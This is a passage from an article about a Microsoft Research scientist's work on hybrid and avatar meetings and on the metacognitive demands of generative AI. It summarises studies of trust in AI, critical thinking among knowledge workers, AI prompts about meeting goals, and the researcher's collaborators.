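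Placing voices is harder in hybrid meetings, because people in the same room already hear one another from real directions. In a second 2023 paper, Jeremy Hyrkas, Tankelevitch and seven colleagues asked where voices should seem to come from for people in the room and for remote participants wearing headsets.

Hybrid meetings have problems besides sound. People in the room can turn towards one another, point at things and see who is looking at whom, while remote participants usually appear as a row of faces on a screen. Payod Panda, Tankelevitch and ten colleagues addressed this gap in 2024 with Hybridge, a system meant to connect the two spaces and make hybrid meetings more inclusive and equitable. In a companion paper, the same group compared how much agency remote users had in two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions of the system. This research on human agency did not depend on generative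 AI.

Tankelevitch also worked with Fang Ma and others on an article about meetings in which everyone appears as an avatar. Avatars that followed people's movements through a webcam led to better meeting outcomes and satisfied people more than avatars that responded only to sound or did not move. The article came out in 2025, more than a year after Tankelevitch's first preprint on generative AI, so the research on meetings and the research on generative AI overlapped.

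## What does Tankelevitch study about generative AI, and with whom?

Tankelevitch studies how people decide what to ask of generative AI, how much to trust its output, and when to do the work themselves. Tankelevitch also helps design tools that support those decisions, particularly in meetings. Most of this research is with colleagues at Microsoft Research Cambridge, especially Sean Rintel.

### The demands of using generative AI

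In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2024), Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues compared using generative AI to managing a team. A manager has to know what they want, break it into tasks that other people can understand, judge the results, and decide what to delegate. People using AI have to do much the same, and all of it takes metacognition.

Suppose an engineer has to tell a director by email that a project will be three weeks late. Writing unaided, the engineer would probably use a respectful tone and skip the technical detail without thinking about either. To get the same from an AI system, they have to notice these habits and put them into words. They also have to decide whether the email should apologise, explain the delay or get a new date approved. It may help to split the job up, asking first for a two-sentence summary of the causes and then for an email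 built around it.

If an engineer asks a generative AI system to write an email and the first draft sounds grovelling, the prompt may have been vague, the system may be bad at this kind of email, or the engineer may have been unlucky, since the same prompt can produce different results. The right response depends on the cause, which people often misjudge. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts tried to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The participants drew firm conclusions from little experience, and avoided effective prompts even after an interviewer had shown them that these worked.

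The second draft reads well, but it blames the whole delay on a supplier who caused only part of it. To catch this, the engineer needs a realistic sense of how well they can judge such drafts. Psychologists distinguish between calibration and resolution in this kind of self-assessment. Someone who feels 80% sure of every draft, and is right about 80% of them, has good calibration. But they have poor resolution, because they are just as confident about the bad drafts and so can't use their confidence to decide which ones to reread.

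AI may also make people overconfident. In earlier experiments, people thought answers more likely to be correct because they appeared sooner after the question. Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that a polished email that arrives in seconds could have the same effect, but they are extrapolating from other tasks.

By now the engineer has spent twenty minutes on a short email and has to decide whether to use AI for the next one. To decide well, they need to judge accurately how well they would do with and without it. Research on reminders suggests that people often misjudge this. People with less confidence in their memory rely on reminders more, even after researchers account for how good their memory is. An underconfident engineer might likewise use AI for emails they would write better alone.

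### Possible remedies

Tankelevitch and colleagues proposed two overlapping kinds of remedy. One is to improve people's metacognition while they work. Before writing anything, the system could ask the engineer who the email is for and what the director needs to decide. Later, it could ask how sure they are about the causes of the delay, and let them postpone that check until just before sending.

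The other is to design systems that require less metacognition. For example, the system could highlight the sentence about the supplier as uncertain, or show which part of the prompt produced the grovelling. A few well-chosen settings, such as one for tone, would also save the engineer from describing everything. But users have to understand each setting, so a larger number may suit experienced users better than beginners.

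Answering questions and reading warnings also takes effort. Someone who has to answer six questions before sending a three-line email will reasonably turn the feature off. The researchers recognised this problem, and their mock-ups for ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot products let people skip or dismiss the help, but they did not test the mock-ups.

### What have researchers tested since?

For this conceptual paper, Tankelevitch and his co-authors applied existing psychology to early studies of generative AI, many of them about programmers using GitHub Copilot, rather than running their own experiment. They posted the first version in December 2023. Newer systems may need less careful prompting, but they can produce longer and more convincing work, which could be harder to judge.

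It is also debatable how many of these difficulties are metacognitive. A person who misjudges a chatbot because nobody has explained how it works mainly needs information. Tankelevitch and colleagues accept that poor feedback from the system was part of the problem in the chatbot study. Their better evidence for a metacognitive difficulty is that people kept avoiding prompts they had seen work. They also cite a study that found no over-reliance among beginners learning to program with AI.

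Some later evidence supports their concern about confidence. Forshaw (2026), in *The Metacognition Paradox*, describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on reasoning tasks by 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by 4 points. People also overestimate themselves without AI, so the important comparison is with how much people overestimate themselves when working unaided.

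There is less evidence about the remedies. Microsoft Research's project page *Tools for Thought* (2024, updated October 2026) summarises a 16-person study by some of Tankelevitch's colleagues, in which an AI system generated buttons and checkboxes to help people refine their requests. Participants felt more in control, but the controls took more mental effort and made the system less predictable.

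The same page describes a paper Tankelevitch co-authored on a randomised experiment in secondary schools. Students who took notes understood and remembered a text better than those who used only a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The experiment provides stronger evidence of cause and effect than most of the group's research, but it concerns learning rather than the proposed remedies.

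Other researchers have since built on the argument. *Orality* (2026) cites it when it presents a tool that helps people clarify their thoughts by speaking. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) applies metacognitive support to office work.

### Does AI make people think less critically?

Tankelevitch's best-known research on generative AI is a survey of knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three times they had used it, and the researchers kept 936 of these examples.

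For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. They then said whether AI had changed how much effort six mental activities took, such as recalling facts, analysing a problem and evaluating the quality of work.

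Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to do so when they were more confident in the AI, and more likely when they were more confident in themselves. The researchers estimated these associations with a logistic regression, which gives a coefficient $\beta$ for each kind of confidence. Each extra point of confidence multiplies the odds of reporting critical thinking by $e^{\beta}$. The last column of the table shows the resulting probability for someone who would otherwise have a 60% chance of reporting it.

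| Confidence in | $\beta$ | Change in odds per point | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI doing the task | −0.69 | −50% | 43% |
| Oneself doing the task | 0.26 | +30% | 66% |
| Oneself evaluating the output | 0.31 | +36% | 67% |

The evidence is much stronger for confidence in the AI (p < 0.001) than for the two kinds of self-confidence (p = 0.026 and p = 0.046). In a study of AI-assisted chess that the metacognition paper had emphasised, by contrast, self-confidence, rather than confidence in the AI, predicted how much people relied on the AI. The two studies measured different things, but the survey gives some reason to pay more attention to what people believe about the AI.

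Most participants said that AI reduced the effort of all six activities. The reduction was least common for evaluation, at 55% of the relevant examples. Their comments suggest that some of the effort had shifted from finding information to verifying it. One nurse, for example, checked an AI-written leaflet on diabetes against hospital guidelines. Others had little time to check, such as a sales representative with a daily quota who used AI to save time.

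The survey cannot show that AI weakens people's thinking, because it recorded what participants remembered and considered critical thinking, not how well they thought. Lee and colleagues concede that some participants mistook using less effort overall when working with AI for using less effort to think critically.

Even if everyone reported accurately, the associations could have other causes. Correcting spelling is easy for AI and leaves little to check, so people will have high confidence in the AI and think less critically without any harm to their abilities. The researchers accounted for broad types of task, but not for how difficult or important each one was. Thinking less critically could also cause the higher confidence, because people who never check an AI's work won't find the mistakes that would reduce their confidence in it.

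The survey also questioned people only once, so it could not show whether their thinking weakened over time. To find out, researchers would need to test people's thinking repeatedly, ideally after randomly assigning some of them to work without AI.

Lee and colleagues say that their analysis "does not establish causation". They also note that they surveyed only fluent English speakers, that their sample was young and comfortable with technology, and that people's confidence may not match their ability. Their conclusion that AI can inhibit critical engagement relies partly on participants' own explanations. When discussing why they had not thought critically, 83 of the 319 mentioned trusting or relying on AI. These explanations are useful evidence about individual occasions, but they don't show lasting damage.

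News coverage made the result sound more like a finding about ability. Fortune (2025) reported that leaning too much on tools such as ChatGPT was associated with "weaker critical thinking", whereas the researchers had asked people whether they thought critically at all. The paper's alarming phrase "atrophied and unprepared" appears in its introduction, where the researchers summarise a 1983 argument about automation.

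### Can AI keep a meeting to its goals?

Tankelevitch has also studied AI that prompts people to think about what a meeting is for. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), Chen, Scott and colleagues showed two prototypes to 15 employees of a global technology company. Tankelevitch and Xinyue Chen contributed equally to the study.

It was an interview study rather than a controlled experiment. Participants supplied recordings of 12 real meetings, and some participants had attended the same one. In hour-long sessions, they watched short segments with each prototype running and imagined how they would have reacted during the meeting. The order of the prototypes varied.

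The passive prototype showed the conversation topics beside the goals the AI had inferred and linked them with coloured bands. The active one interrupted with a question if the meeting had no clear goal after five minutes or seemed to be drifting. Attendees could then vote on whether to stop and discuss it.

Such help might be useful because only four of the 12 recorded meetings had clearly stated goals, although five had a written agenda and eight had a spoken one. An agenda might list "budget" without indicating whether the group is supposed to approve it or just hear about it.

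Eleven of the 15 participants valued the prototypes mainly for clarifying goals. With the active prototype, 13 began by asking what the meeting was for. With the passive one, ten started by interpreting the AI's suggestions instead of thinking of their own goals. Six at first accepted the AI's goals as accurate, then found discrepancies when the interviewer questioned them further. A display meant to encourage reflection could therefore also lead to over-reliance on the AI.

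Each design had social and practical drawbacks. Six participants said the passive display was easy to ignore, while four found the active questions intrusive and five felt pressure to respond. Of the 11 participants who were not managers, six worried that the active prototype would expose them for going off topic. Some people wanted private prompts for this reason, although these may do little to redirect a group.

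The prototypes differed in how forcefully they intervened and how much interpretation the AI did, so the study can't show which difference caused these reactions. It also didn't measure whether either prototype improved a meeting, because all the meetings were already over. Yet Microsoft Research, in a heading on its Tools for Thought page that covers this study and others, says that AI reflection on meeting goals "improves effectiveness". The study supports only the weaker claim that people thought such reflection could help.

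Microsoft has a commercial interest in these questions because it sells Copilot for products such as Word and Teams. About a fifth of the people in the critical-thinking survey used Copilot within Microsoft software. This does not make the findings unreliable, and the survey suggests that confidence in AI goes with less critical thinking, which does not help Microsoft sell it. The interest may matter more in the choice of remedies, since a company that sells AI has more reason to study how to improve it than when people would be better off without it.

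### AI and human agency

Tankelevitch wants generative AI to help people "think clearly and act more intentionally" when they work together. In a talk at the Microsoft Research Forum, Tankelevitch (2024) said that AI had "tremendous potential" to transform work but was still hard to use well, which is a reason to change how it supports people.

Tankelevitch developed the idea with researchers from universities and other companies at the Tools for Thought workshop at CHI in Yokohama in April 2025. The workshop brought together 56 people and included 34 papers and portfolios chosen from more than 70 submissions. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results.

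They favour AI that helps people reason towards their own answer over AI that supplies one for them to check. Before drafting the email about the late project, such a tool might ask the engineer which causes the director needs to know about. The engineer would then understand the reasoning behind the email and be more likely to notice an unfair sentence about the supplier.

Tankelevitch and colleagues take seriously the objection that people have always used tools to avoid mental work, and often benefit from it. They question whether "laziness" is the right word when people may be saving their energy for something more important, and suggest looking at whole workflows rather than single tasks. For example, someone who lets AI format a report could have more time to think about its conclusions, but letting AI choose those conclusions might defeat the purpose of writing it.

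They also worry that the people most likely to depend on AI may benefit least. In one workshop paper, students who already understood a programming problem asked the AI specific questions and performed better. Those who didn't asked vaguer questions and followed the AI down unproductive paths. The stronger students might well have done better without AI too, so the study is better evidence of how people use AI than of whether it widens the gap between them.

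Tankelevitch's 2026 paper with Rintel, which Microsoft Research lists as *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration*, is also about goals. In computing, something is "first-class" if a program can store it, refer to it and change it directly. A chatbot usually has to infer a person's goal from their messages, but a system that treated the goal as first-class could display it for the person to correct.

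### The collaborators

Rintel co-authored 16 of the 21 distinct works listed on Tankelevitch's dblp page in September 2025, counting a preprint and its published version as one. Rintel studies meetings and how people work with AI, and he and Tankelevitch have worked together on both. Their joint work includes research on spatial audio, the metacognition paper, the survey and the meeting-goal prototypes.

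Advait Sarkar co-wrote five of the works with Tankelevitch, including the metacognition paper and the survey. Sarkar argues that AI should challenge people's reasoning instead of simply obeying them, and presented a prototype based on this idea at TEDAI Vienna in September 2025. He and other colleagues ran a study of 24 people in which brief critiques beside an AI's suggestions led participants to question the suggestions more and choose more varied shortlists. Tankelevitch's approach overlaps with Sarkar's but puts more emphasis on making AI less demanding to use.

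Abigail Sellen, the social scientist who was directing the laboratory in 2024, has also co-written five papers with Tankelevitch. They include the metacognition paper and research on hybrid meetings and on AI in universities.

Payod Panda, a co-author of nine works, helps build and study meeting prototypes. One, CoExplorer, uses AI to turn a calendar invitation into a goal and a sequence of phases, then rearranges the screen for each phase. Ava Elizabeth Scott, a co-author of six works, led research on what people think meetings are for. In interviews with 21 workers, Scott, Tankelevitch and Rintel found that some saw meetings as a way to reach a specific outcome, while others valued discussion and connection for their own sake. An AI that treats every digression as a problem would serve the second group badly.

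Viktor Kewenig and Auste Simkute have each co-authored three works with Tankelevitch. Kewenig contributed equally with Tankelevitch to the metacognition paper and also worked on the school experiment. Simkute led a paper on how AI can reduce productivity, for example by interrupting people or leaving them to supervise work they used to do. Simkute also led an interview study of 26 students and 11 educators at two British universities, which found that students often used AI differently from how educators expected.

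Tankelevitch's Microsoft profile names Clara Colombatto, who is not on the 2025 list, as a collaborator on a pilot project about metacognition and trust in human-AI collaboration. The project is part of a Microsoft programme called AI, Cognition, and the Economy.
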